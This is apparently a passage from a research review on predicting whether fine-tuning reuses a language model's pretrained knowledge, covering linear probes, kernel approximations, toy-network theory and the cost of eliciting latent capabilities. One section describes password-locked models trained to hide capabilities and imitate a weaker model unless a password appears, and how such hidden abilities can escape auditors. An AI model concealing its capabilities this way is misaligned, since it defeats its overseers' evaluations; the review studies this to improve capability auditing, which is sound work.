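Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, applied frozen linear probes to language models on a much larger scale. They invent new facts that depend on facts the model has already learned. For example, a base model has learned that Paris is in Europe and Tokyo is in Asia. They assign each continent a random animal, say crab for Europe and zebra for Asia. They then fine-tune the model on sentences about an imaginary novel in which the emblem of Paris is the crab and the emblem of Tokyo is the zebra. The sentences never mention continents or explain the rule. They then test the model on a place that was not in the fine-tuning data, such as Munich.

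Because the animals are random, the model can reliably get Munich right only by using something it learned about Munich in pretraining. Mehri and Schütze call a fact active if it supports this kind of generalisation, and inert if the model can recall it but can't use it in the task.

They ran the experiment on 70 relations, such as the city where a company has its headquarters or the population band of a town, in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned all the weights until every model gave the right label for every subject in its training data, so any differences between relations come from how well the models generalise rather than how well they fit the data.

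The predictor, called Pre-linearity, is a linear probe's accuracy at reading the original answer ("Europe") from the base model's activations at the subject's last token, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. To limit overfitting, they first compressed the activations to 16 dimensions, a number fixed in advance. They chose the layer by cross-validation and did not use the places held out for the final test in the probe. They compared Pre-linearity with Recall, which is how often the base model gives the right answer to a prompt such as "Paris is located in".

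| Predictor of generalisation | Correlation across the 70 relations (range over 11 models) |
|---|---|
| Pre-linearity | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Pre-linearity, controlling for Recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Pre-linearity, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for Pre-linearity | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four controls are Recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large pretraining corpus. Controlling for them means removing from both measures whatever the controls can predict, then correlating what remains. Recall looks like a decent predictor by itself mostly because the facts that models recall well also tend to be linearly readable.

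The result does not seem to depend on the details of the set-up. In the smallest model, replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93, and reassigning the animals with new random seeds gave 0.92 to 0.93.

The fine-tuned models' mistakes show that the probe has some success with individual subjects as well as whole relations. If the zebra stands for Asia and a fine-tuned model gives Munich the zebra, it has treated Munich as if it were in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 errors back in this way and checked which of several explanations matched each wrong answer, splitting the credit when more than one did. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors so that any match was a coincidence. The base model's own three highest-ranked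 answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. About two-thirds of the errors matched neither set of answers.

This comes closer to a usable forecast than the earlier studies. Mehri and Schütze did not predict individual runs in advance, but their probe needs only the base model and the training subjects, so someone could fit a line to 69 relations and use it to predict the 70th before fine-tuning. With a correlation of 0.90, such a line accounts for about 81% of the variation between relations in the data used to fit it. The crude rule of forecasting from the base model's score on the new task would be useless here, because the labels are random and the base model should score at about chance on all 70 new relations.

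It is less clear that linearity itself matters. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* that being extractable by a linear probe is not the same as being easy to extract. For example, two classes may be separated by a simple curve that a small neural network can find but a linear probe cannot. Linear probes can also overfit. Immer and colleagues propose choosing the probe for each set of activations by how probable it makes the labels, averaged over the weights it might plausibly have before training. This penalises both probes too simple to fit the labels and probes flexible enough to fit almost anything. For some tasks, the best probe of BERT by this standard was non-linear. Mehri and Schütze showed that a linear probe predicts better than recall does, but a non-linear probe might predict at least as well.

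### Reusing a feature or reusing a circuit

Good generalisation is stronger evidence of reuse in Mehri and Schütze's experiment than in most others, because the information about Munich must come from pretraining. But at least two mechanisms could produce this generalisation. The fine-tuned model might recall "Europe" as the base model does and then convert it to "crab", which would be a wrapper. Or fine-tuning might build a direct route from the representation of Munich to "crab" that bypasses the circuit for recalling continents. Both mechanisms reuse the base model's representation of Munich, but only the wrapper reuses the recall circuit.

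The comparison with Recall slightly favours the direct route. If fine-tuning only added a wrapper to the recall circuit, the facts the base model recalls best should generalise best, and the fine-tuned model's mistakes should resemble the base model's. Both patterns are present, but weaker than the corresponding patterns for the probe. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because a particular prompt may fail to elicit an answer that the base model has stored. A better test would be to switch off the recall circuit in the fine-tuned model and see whether it still answers "crab".

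The evidence is also correlational, and a common cause could explain it. Pretraining text may mention some relations, such as which continent a place is in, in so many contexts that they become both linearly readable and easy to build on. Mehri and Schütze controlled for how often the subjects appear in pretraining text, but not for how often the relation appears. Lovering and colleagues raise a similar caveat about their own results. They suggest testing causation by training the model on an intermediate task that makes a feature more extractable, then checking whether later fine-tuning relies on that feature more.

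The counting model shows which parts of a mechanistic forecast a probe could supply. When every training string has one more *b* than *a*, the model can use the number of *a*'s as a shortcut. If the number of *a*'s has a much shorter code than the number of *b*'s, Lovering and colleagues' results suggest that the model will learn the wrapper unless enough training strings break the pattern. In this simple case, a correct forecast of behaviour would identify the wrapper.

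Now suppose the data do break the pattern, so the model has to count *b*'s. If a probe can decode the number of *b*'s from the base model's activations, the model may already have a weak *b* counter that fine-tuning could strengthen. But the activations might only record which letters are present, and the probe might compute the count itself. If the probe can't decode the number, rewiring and replacement both remain possible, because a probe detects information in the activations, not the heads and MLPs that produce or use it.

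A probe of the base model also takes no account of the training recipe, which affected the outcome in Jain and colleagues' counting models.

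## Can a kernel approximation tell in advance whether features will change?

A probe can show what a base model represents, but not how training on a particular dataset would change it. The base model's gradients measure how fast its output changes as each weight changes, which helps estimate a dataset's effect before fine-tuning, provided the weights move only a little. If the estimate stays accurate throughout a run, the run is in the kernel regime, and the model's features barely change. If the features do change, the run involves feature learning.

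### Expanding the model around its pretrained weights

Let f(x; θ) be one of the model's outputs on an input x, such as its score for the word "great". Here θ is the list of all the weights, and θ₀ is their pretrained values. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. For a small change in the weights,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This is the first-order expansion of the model. It is still a complicated function of the input, but it is linear in the weights.

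Now suppose a developer takes one step of gradient descent on a training example x′. The step changes the weights by −ηχ∇f(x′; θ₀), where η is the learning rate and χ is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the output (roughly, how wrong the output is). Putting this into the expansion gives the change in the output on any other input x:

f(x; θ₁) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ −ηχ K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

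K is the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). Its value for two inputs is large when the model's outputs on them depend on the same weights in the same way, so that training on one input also changes the output on the other.

If the gradients stay the same throughout training, every step has this form with the same K. The fine-tuned model is then the base model plus a weighted sum of kernel values, f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), with one term for each training example. Finding the αᵢ that best fit the labels is called kernel regression, and it doesn't require fine-tuning the model.

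In this literature, the "features" of an input are usually the derivatives of the model's output on that input with respect to each weight, not the directions in activation space that represent concepts. "Fixed features" means that these derivatives hardly change during training.

### A model with two weights

The smallest example is a network that computes f(x) = a·b·x. Its gradient with respect to (a, b) is (bx, ax), so its kernel is K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′. If training changes a by Δa and b by Δb, the output at x = 1 becomes ab + bΔa + aΔb + ΔaΔb. The linear approximation omits only ΔaΔb.

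Suppose we train this network on a single example, x = 1, with a label that is 1 higher than the initial output. The result depends on the size of the starting weights:

| | Large starting weights | Small starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| a and b before training | 3 and 3 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| a and b after training | 3.16 and 3.16 | 1.005 and 1.005 |
| Output before and after | 9 and 10 | 0.01 and 1.01 |
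| Change according to the linear approximation | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| K(1, 1) before and after | 18 and 20 | 0.02 and 2.02 |

The linear approximation accounts for 97% of the change in the output when training starts from large weights, but only 18% when it starts from small weights. In the small-weight case, the kernel also grows a hundredfold.

Kernel regression nevertheless gives the right answer in both cases. With small weights, it turns 0.01x into 1.01x, the same function that training produces. So good results from kernel regression do not show that training was close to linear.

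A run can also be non-linear without creating a new mechanism. The network with small weights multiplies its input by a and b both before and after training, and training only makes this path about a hundred times stronger. As in the counting model with a weak *b* counter, the outcome is reweighting, even though the run is far outside the kernel regime.

### Fourteen tasks with and without a prompt

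Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied when fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime. They require that the change in the model's output be close to its first-order approximation and that the gradients stay close to their values before training.

They proved that fine-tuning can meet both conditions in the limit of an infinitely wide network. They mainly assume that wider pretrained networks do better on the new task even without fine-tuning, so that χ shrinks towards zero as the width grows and fine-tuning needs to adjust the network only slightly.

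The assumption is plausible only if the new task resembles pretraining. A prompt can create that resemblance. Malladi and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that learned to fill in blanks in text. To classify a film review, they added "It was ___" and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". The standard alternative is to attach a new, randomly initialised classifier. This classifier has no information about the task, so making the pretrained network wider does not bring χ to zero.

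Prompts made a large difference. With 16 training examples per label on SST-2, a film-review task, fine-tuning with a prompt reached 89.0% accuracy and kernel regression reached 88.3%. Without a prompt, fine-tuning reached 79.7% and kernel regression 62.3%, even though the researchers had first trained the new classifier on frozen activations to give it a good start.

Malladi and colleagues tested 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. Kernel regression consistently solved 12 of them, meaning it reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Eight tasks also consistently showed kernel behaviour during fine-tuning. A task met this test if the linear approximation, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel changed by less than a set amount. The researchers chose these thresholds by hand, so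 the count of eight is somewhat arbitrary.

The table gives accuracy (in %) on five of the tasks, with 64 examples per label and the Adam optimiser.

| Task | Base model | Kernel regression | Linear approximation at fine-tuned weights | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 79.0 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 71.9 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 51.2 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 74.2 |
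| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 48.1 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 67.9 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (SNLI) | 49.8 | 64.1 | 56.9 | 76.9 |

The linear approximation recovers 93% of the improvement on the film reviews, 40% on QNLI, 35% on MNLI and 26% on SNLI. Kernel regression does better on SNLI, so a better linear solution existed than the one the actual run's weights give.

Besides these three tasks, kernel behaviour was consistently absent in TREC (sorting questions by type) and MPQA (judging whether a phrase is positive or negative). Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. The TREC prompt was little more than a colon, and the MPQA prompt was written to follow a full sentence, although many MPQA examples are only a word or two long. On MNLI and SNLI, joining two sentences with "Maybe" often produced ungrammatical text. These explanations are reasonable, but Malladi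 and colleagues offered them after seeing the results.

The remaining task, classifying news articles by topic, shows that kernel behaviour also depends on the training settings. Kernel regression solved the task, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate would also have solved it, but they chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy, which was larger and took the run out of the kernel regime.

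The base model's score is not a reliable substitute for these measurements. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa scored far above chance on MNLI and SNLI, but neither task showed kernel behaviour. MRPC, a paraphrase task, did show it, even though RoBERTa started near chance there. If kernel behaviour is related to reuse, these results count against the crude rule that a high initial score predicts reuse.

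The amount of data may also affect how closely kernel regression matches fine-tuning. On MRPC, kernel regression trailed fine-tuning with plain gradient descent by 0.5 points with 16 examples per label, 3.6 points with 64 and 8.5 points with 512. Most developers fine-tune on far more than 512 examples per label.

Fine-tuning also tends to use Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Malladi and colleagues derived a kernel for Adam by treating each early step as depending only on the signs of the gradients. They caution that this approximation describes early training, and it is unclear how well it applies to longer runs.

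### Keeping a run close to linear

Changing the training so that it stays close to linear can make a kernel forecast more reliable. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) did this by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. In practice, they applied the penalty only at steps where moving the weights back would also reduce the original loss.

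They then proved a bound on the distance between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linearised counterpart. Let E₀ be the base model's error on the training data, L a limit on how fast the outputs change as the weights move, and L′ a limit on how fast the gradients change. After training for time t, the distance is at most

2L²E₀ · (4L′E₀/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

The bound is tighter if the base model already fits the data well or if its gradients change slowly. It holds only while the weights stay in a region where L and L′ are valid, and a large enough λ keeps them there.

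However, the bound keeps growing as training continues. It grows with the square of the training time when there is almost no penalty, and in proportion to the training time when the penalty is very heavy. No penalty, however heavy, brings the bound to zero, because the linearised model in the proof trains without the penalty and can move away from a fine-tuned model that the penalty holds in place.

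The bound would also be hard to use in a real forecast. The theorem depends on how much the output changes as the weights move, but Rahimi Afzal and colleagues estimated how much it differs between pairs of inputs. The proof also assumes squared loss and plain gradient descent, while their experiments used cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a variant of Adam.

The method was tested by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA. On SST-2, raising the penalty from zero to its highest setting (λ = 50) reduced the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.29. The difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models fell much less, from 2.79 to 1.71, and was larger at several intermediate penalties than with no penalty. Accuracy was 91.6% without a penalty, 91.2% at λ = 10 and 89.3% at λ = 50. The penalty therefore reliably keeps the weights close to where they started, but its effect on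 linearity is weaker and less regular.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the kernel to predict performance. Before training, they calculated the kernel for 32 examples and its condition number, which is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, after adding a small constant to each. The eigenvalues measure how easily training can shift the outputs in different patterns across the examples. They expected a lower condition number to mean better results. When they trained the same set of weights on four datasets, accuracy rose as the condition number fell. The condition numbers were 2,320, 451, 39 and 9.6, and the corresponding accuracies were 73.3%, 83.6%, 88.2% and 89.5%.

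For Yelp, the largest dataset, this calculation took about four minutes, compared with nearly 13 hours of fine-tuning. But the ranking covers only four datasets and may mostly reflect how hard they are. When the researchers varied which weights to train on the IMDb film reviews, the condition number ranged from 9.6 to 5,899 while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. They argue that such comparisons are unfair because the added constant should change with the choice of weights. The ranking was also imperfect for another model, OPT-125M, which reached 82.1% accuracy on Yelp and 70.0% on IMDb, although IMDb had the lower condition number.

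Even a perfect version of this method would forecast only a score. The paper's appendix limits the analysis of linearity to runs with the explicit penalty, although the title implies an explanation of fine-tuning in general.

### Accuracy, linearity and reuse

Showing that kernel regression matches the final accuracy does not establish that the run stayed close to linear, and neither result establishes that the model reused its mechanism. Each claim needs different evidence, and only part of that evidence is available before training.

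A forecaster can run kernel regression before fine-tuning and use its accuracy to predict the fine-tuned model's, but can only check whether the two match after training. Even a match is limited evidence that the model behaved like a kernel during fine-tuning, because only eight of the 12 tasks that Malladi and colleagues solved with kernel regression also showed consistent kernel behaviour.

The test for whether the run stayed close to linear puts the fine-tuned weights into the linear approximation, so it can only be run after training. Malladi and colleagues suggest a check that uses only pretrained models. If χ is smaller in a wider version of the same model, the task may meet the main assumption of their theory. But they describe this condition as necessary, not sufficient, and public models that differ only in width are hard to find. They had to compare RoBERTa-base with RoBERTa-large,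 which is also deeper.

A kernel calculation alone can't show that a fine-tuned model reuses a mechanism. Theorists originally developed the neural tangent kernel for infinitely wide, randomly initialized networks, which can learn a task entirely in the kernel regime even though they have no trained mechanism to reuse. Neither Malladi and colleagues nor Rahimi Afzal and colleagues traced circuits, so their results don't show which components the fine-tuned models depend on.

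Still, linearity makes some kinds of replacement less likely. Suppose fine-tuning builds a new circuit in which an attention head learns to write a signal that the base model never used, and an MLP learns to read it. If both connections start at zero, their contribution to the output is the product of two changes, like ΔaΔb in the two-weight network. The first-order approximation leaves out that product, so a run that depended heavily on this circuit would not look linear. But a new connection to an existing signal could look linear, so linearity does not rule out rewiring.

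### Which features are cheapest to use?

In some simple networks, one can calculate what determines whether fine-tuning reuses old features or learns new ones. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies diagonal linear networks, which are essentially many copies of the two-weight network side by side. Each input coordinate has its own first-layer weight w and output weight v, and the network multiplies the coordinate by their product β. The network has separate pathways for positive and negative values of β. A coordinate counts as a feature that the network uses if its β is not zero.

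The researchers pretrained the network on a task that depended on a small share of the coordinates, typically 10%. The fine-tuning task could depend on the same coordinates, different ones or a mixture. Before fine-tuning, they reset the output weights to a chosen size γ and arranged the pathways so the network's output started at zero.

Many settings of β fit the fine-tuning data. Anguita and colleagues proved that training chooses the one with the lowest total cost, where the cost of using a coordinate depends on a quantity that one can call its readiness:

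readiness = 2c(1 + s)(1 + √(1 + (β_pre/c)²)) + γ².

Here β_pre is the coordinate's β after pretraining, and c measures the overall size of the weights at the start of pretraining. The relative scale s runs from −1, when the starting output weights are much larger than the first-layer weights, to 1, when they are much smaller. When readiness is high compared with β, the penalty is about β² divided by twice the readiness, so it is smaller for readier features.

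Pretraining affects the penalty only through β_pre. We can use the formula to compare the penalty for setting β to 1 for a feature that had β_pre = 1 and for one that pretraining left at zero. If the starting weights are small and balanced (c = 0.001 and s = 0) and the output weights are reset to zero, the penalty for the new feature is about 13 times that for the old one. If the output weights are much larger at the start of pretraining (s = −0.999), it is only about twice as large. With balanced weights and output weights reset to 10, it is 2% larger, because γ² dominates the sum.

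Anguita and colleagues identify four regimes, which they describe as "lazy" (the kernel regime) or "rich" (feature learning). A rich network tends toward solutions that use few features, while a lazy one spreads its changes over many.

| Regime | When it occurs | Does fine-tuning favour pretrained features? |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, pretraining-dependent | Small starting weights, larger in the first layer | Yes, strongly |
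| Lazy, pretraining-independent | Very large starting weights, or large reset output weights | No |
| Rich, pretraining-independent | Starting weights much larger in the output layer, then output weights reset near zero | No |
| Rich, pretraining-dependent | Intermediate relative scales, with small starting weights and small reset output weights | Partly |

A network in the kernel (lazy) regime may not use its pretrained features, and a network in the rich regime may use them while also learning new ones. However, a network's bias toward pretrained features and its bias toward using few features cannot both be as strong as possible.

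The overlap between the tasks determines whether these preferences help. A strong preference for pretrained features lets the network learn from less data if the new task needs the same features as the old one. A weaker preference can be better if the new task needs only a tenth of those features, because the network also has to discard the rest. The preference matters little if the network had too little pretraining data to learn the old task well.

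In this model, a forecaster could calculate the preference for old features before fine-tuning from the starting scales and the pretrained solution. Anguita and colleagues checked whether the starting scales also matter in ResNet-18, a standard image network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in an image dataset and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this with 50 random choices of classes. As the theory predicts, smaller starting weights in the earlier layers generally improved accuracy on new images after fine-tuning, though the individual settings did not always rank in a consistent order. The final layer also used fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, and these largely overlapped with the pretrained ones. Both results are expected in the rich, pretraining-dependent regime, but they only describe the shape of the representation and don't identify a circuit.

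### Learning a missing feature without losing the old ones

In a diagonal network, a "new" feature is an input coordinate that was already available. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that has to build the missing feature. The target function is a sum of m + 1 features, each of which responds to one direction in the input. After pretraining, m neurons already point in the right directions, and one spare neuron is very small and points in a random direction.

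Boursier and Flammarion assume that the output weights train much faster than the hidden ones, so the output weights are always at their best values for the current hidden neurons. The hidden neurons then keep their lengths and only change direction. Each neuron turns at a speed proportional to its gradient divided by the square of its length. For gradients of equal size, a neuron of length 0.01 therefore turns 10,000 times as fast as one of length 1. In the limit where a spare neuron's length goes to zero, the pretrained neurons stay still while the spare one turns towards the missing feature.

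With high probability, the network provably recovers the missing feature from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, however many features it already has. Learning everything from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to m × d. The proof requires the features to be at right angles to each other and d to be large compared with m². Otherwise, the spare neuron may start in a bad direction and get stuck.

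In the counting model's terms, this is an addition, because the network keeps its old features and still needs them. A different training method can give a worse outcome from the same data and starting weights. Boursier and Flammarion compared several methods in an experiment with 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. Full fine-tuning with equal learning rates fitted the training data almost perfectly, but it distorted the old features and did worse on new data. Training the output weights alone first only delayed the distortion. Training the output weights faster throughout left the old features almost unchanged.

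A penalty on moving the hidden weights, similar to the one Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used, also preserved the old features and still let the network learn the new one. The concepts a model represents can therefore change even when its hidden weights move little. For example, turning a neuron of length 0.01 through a right angle moves the hidden weights by only about 0.014. But the neuron's output weight must grow to about 100 for the new feature to have its full effect, which is probably why applying the penalty to all the weights made performance substantially worse.

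### How much of this applies to language models?

The exact conditions in these two theories probably do not hold for language models. A diagonal network has no attention heads and no layers that build on each other's features, so it cannot represent the difference between rewiring a circuit and replacing it. Anguita and colleagues also reset the output weights before fine-tuning, whereas developers usually keep a language model's output layer. Many language models were pretrained with optimisers and normalisation layers that change how the scale of the weights affects training, so measuring c and s alone would not identify such a model's regime.

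Boursier and Flammarion's result depends on a spare neuron that is much smaller than the useful ones. They argue that pretraining tends to shrink unused features, and they report similar behaviour when they start from a network they had pretrained. But both networks have only two layers. In a transformer, a missing capability may need several new components that work together, and a weak component may already serve other tasks.

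The general lesson that the training recipe matters is more likely to transfer. In both theories, a forecast based only on the pretrained features and the new data can be wrong, because the outcome also depends on the starting scales, each layer's learning rate and any penalty on moving the weights. Malladi and colleagues' explanation of the news task, that a larger learning rate took fine-tuning out of the kernel regime, suggests that something similar happens in at least one real language model.

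The kernel measurements come from real language models, but small ones doing classification. The computation they require makes them hard to test on larger models that write text. Malladi and colleagues treat the score for each label as a separate output, so 96 examples of a task with six labels give a kernel with 576 rows. Doing the same for every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would require 50 million rows for a dataset of 1,000 single-token answers. A forecaster could use fewer outputs or examples, as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did with their 32, or look at the gradients of individual neurons instead of comparing whole inputs. These shortcuts make the calculation feasible, but researchers would need to test them separately against what happens to the model's circuits.

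## Does the cost of eliciting a capability show that it is already there?

Researchers can train the model a little and see how fast it improves, instead of approximating a fine-tuning run with a kernel. A few examples or trainable parameters can hardly contain a whole skill, so if they produce a large improvement, the model probably had most of the skill already. Such training elicits a latent capability rather than teaching the model a new one. The elicitation cost is the data, trainable parameters or bits of information needed to elicit a capability.

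### Measuring the cost in bits

The number of examples is a crude measure, because a long worked solution carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Donoway and colleagues count bits with a quantity called excess description length (EDL). It relies on online coding, like Voita and Titov's probes, but here the language model itself learns to predict the labels. EDL is what the training labels cost while the model learns, minus what the same number of new labels would cost under the final model:

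EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

Here ℓ is the loss on label yᵢ given input xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the model's weights after the first i − 1 examples, and n is the number of examples. L_test(θ*) is the average loss on a new label under the final weights θ*.

The subtraction removes whatever the model can't learn. If each label is a random choice from eight options, encoding a label takes about 3 bits both during and after training, so EDL is close to zero even if the model memorises the training labels.

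### Choosing a rule or learning a hundred facts

Two of Donoway and colleagues' toy models show how eliciting and teaching might differ. In the first, the base model can already apply eight rules, and training only has to identify the one the developer wants. Suppose each rule gives a different answer to the first question. The model gives each answer a probability of 1/8, so encoding the first label takes 3 bits. That label identifies the rule, so later labels add no bits, and EDL is 3 bits however large the dataset is.

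In the second, the model has to learn 100 unrelated facts, and each example shows it one fact at random. Suppose that a label costs 3 bits if the fact is new and nothing if the model has seen it before. If u is the number of examples divided by 100, the model has seen about 1 − e^(−u) of the facts, and

EDL ≈ 300 · [1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)].

After 100 examples, the model has been trained on about 63 facts, so encoding the labels took 189.6 bits. Encoding another 100 labels would take 110.4 bits, because the model still hasn't learned 37% of the facts. EDL is the difference, about 79 bits.

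| Training examples | EDL per example, choosing a rule | EDL per example, learning facts | Total EDL, learning facts | Cost of a new label after learning facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 2.71 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 27 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 79 | 1.10 |
| 179 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 160 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 300 | 0.00 |

When the model only has to choose a rule, EDL per example falls from the start. When it has to learn the facts, EDL per example rises until the model has seen about 83% of them, then falls. Donoway and colleagues propose that the first pattern indicates eliciting a capability and the second indicates teaching one.

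Total EDL can mislead on its own. After ten examples it is lower for the facts (1.4 bits) than for the rule (3 bits), but only because the model has learned so little about the facts. A forecaster therefore has to compare EDL with how much the model has improved. The range of dataset sizes also matters, because someone who tried only datasets of several hundred examples would see EDL per example fall in both cases.

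Learning the answer format can also make teaching look like eliciting. A model may quickly learn to write "The answer is 7" instead of "7", which can make EDL per example fall before the model has learned much of the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, not the words around it.

### How little training is enough?

Donoway and colleagues report both signatures in a preview of their experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In their most informative test, they taught a model a skill such as multiplication before measuring the information thresholds. This turned a teaching task into an eliciting one and cut the thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100. The test is better evidence than a comparison between an easy task and a hard one, because the target task stayed the same. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to several families of language models, also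 reports controlled experiments that link the signatures to prior knowledge.

Donoway and colleagues also report how much information a small adapter, such as LoRA, can hold before it does worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter when eliciting a capability and more than 1 bit per parameter when teaching one. They have no theory that explains these values.

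One can instead hold the data fixed and limit the number of trainable parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper led by Donoway, trained randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the gap between the base model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed. If the base model scores 40% and full fine-tuning reaches 80%, for example, a score of 60% closes half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. Across several kinds of task and model, the relationship fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.

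*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) reports training a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Anyone with the base model and the fixed parts of the adapter could rebuild the fine-tuned model from those 26 bytes, so nearly all of what that model uses to solve the problems must come from pretraining.

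But 13 parameters can make a large change that is spread across the network. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes a version of this adapter in which each trained number scales a fixed random matrix in every adapted part of the network. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 such parts, so adjusting one number can alter 196 weight matrices. A low parameter count is therefore poor evidence for a wrapper in particular.

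The size of the update needed to elicit a capability also depends heavily on the training method. Morris and colleagues got these results only with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The base model's knowledge of mathematics was the same in both cases, so the size of the update can't reflect that knowledge alone.

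The difficulty of the task also matters. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), an image network needed more trainable dimensions to sort pictures into 100 classes than into 10, although the network was almost the same size. A forecaster would need to know how much fine-tuning the same task takes in a model that lacks the capability before calling any particular amount low.

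*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from another model, DeepSeek R1, recovered substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved slightly or got worse, even though they became better at predicting held-out text. This is a problem for prediction-based measures like EDL, because a model can learn predictable wording without solving more problems.

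### Capabilities hidden on purpose

In natural cases, researchers don't know for certain whether a capability was latent. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding capabilities. They fine-tuned models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

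The number of demonstrations needed varied widely, even though every capability was already present. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because multiple-choice answers carry less information and are easier to memorise. If the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, no number of them recovered the full performance.

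Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability, but it worked less well on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B. Pythia-1B is so bad at mathematics that the model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. An auditor relying on this method could have wrongly concluded that the capability was absent.

Greenblatt and colleagues also compared two ways of locking small transformers that applied sequences of simple functions. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning.

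Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Training may have changed something the subjects share, such as a tendency to give correct answers, but the researchers did not trace the mechanism. Capabilities that are latent naturally may be harder to bring out than these, because the locked models were explicitly trained to give good answers.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared ways of recovering capabilities hidden behind passwords. They found that fine-tuning worked best, while showing examples in the prompt or writing the start of the model's answer worked moderately well.

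Together, these experiments show that a high cost is weak evidence that a capability is absent. They provide less evidence about whether a low cost proves that it is present. Testing that would require the same experiments on models known to lack the capability, and Donoway and colleagues' multiplication experiment comes closer to such a test.

### What the base model can already reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning can be classed as only eliciting capabilities or only creating them. The gap that Morris and colleagues found between the two methods might suggest that reinforcement learning elicits capabilities and supervised fine-tuning teaches them. Others assume the reverse, that models only imitate under supervised training and make discoveries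 under reinforcement learning.

One way to distinguish eliciting a capability from creating it uses the model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Training that makes these behaviours more reliable is elicitation, and training that expands the set is creation. Without a limited budget, almost any behaviour would count as accessible, because a language model gives almost any sequence of words some tiny probability.

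Developers who use reinforcement learning often penalise the model for moving far from the base model's probabilities. If p₀(y) is the base model's probability of answer y, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the base model gives the right answer 1% of the time and the same wrong answer 99% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. The right answer's probability rises to 7% if β is 0.5, 60% if β is 0.2 and 99.6% if β is 0.1. A small change in the penalty can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new skill, although the base model could already give the answer.

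Li and Liu distinguish four regimes:

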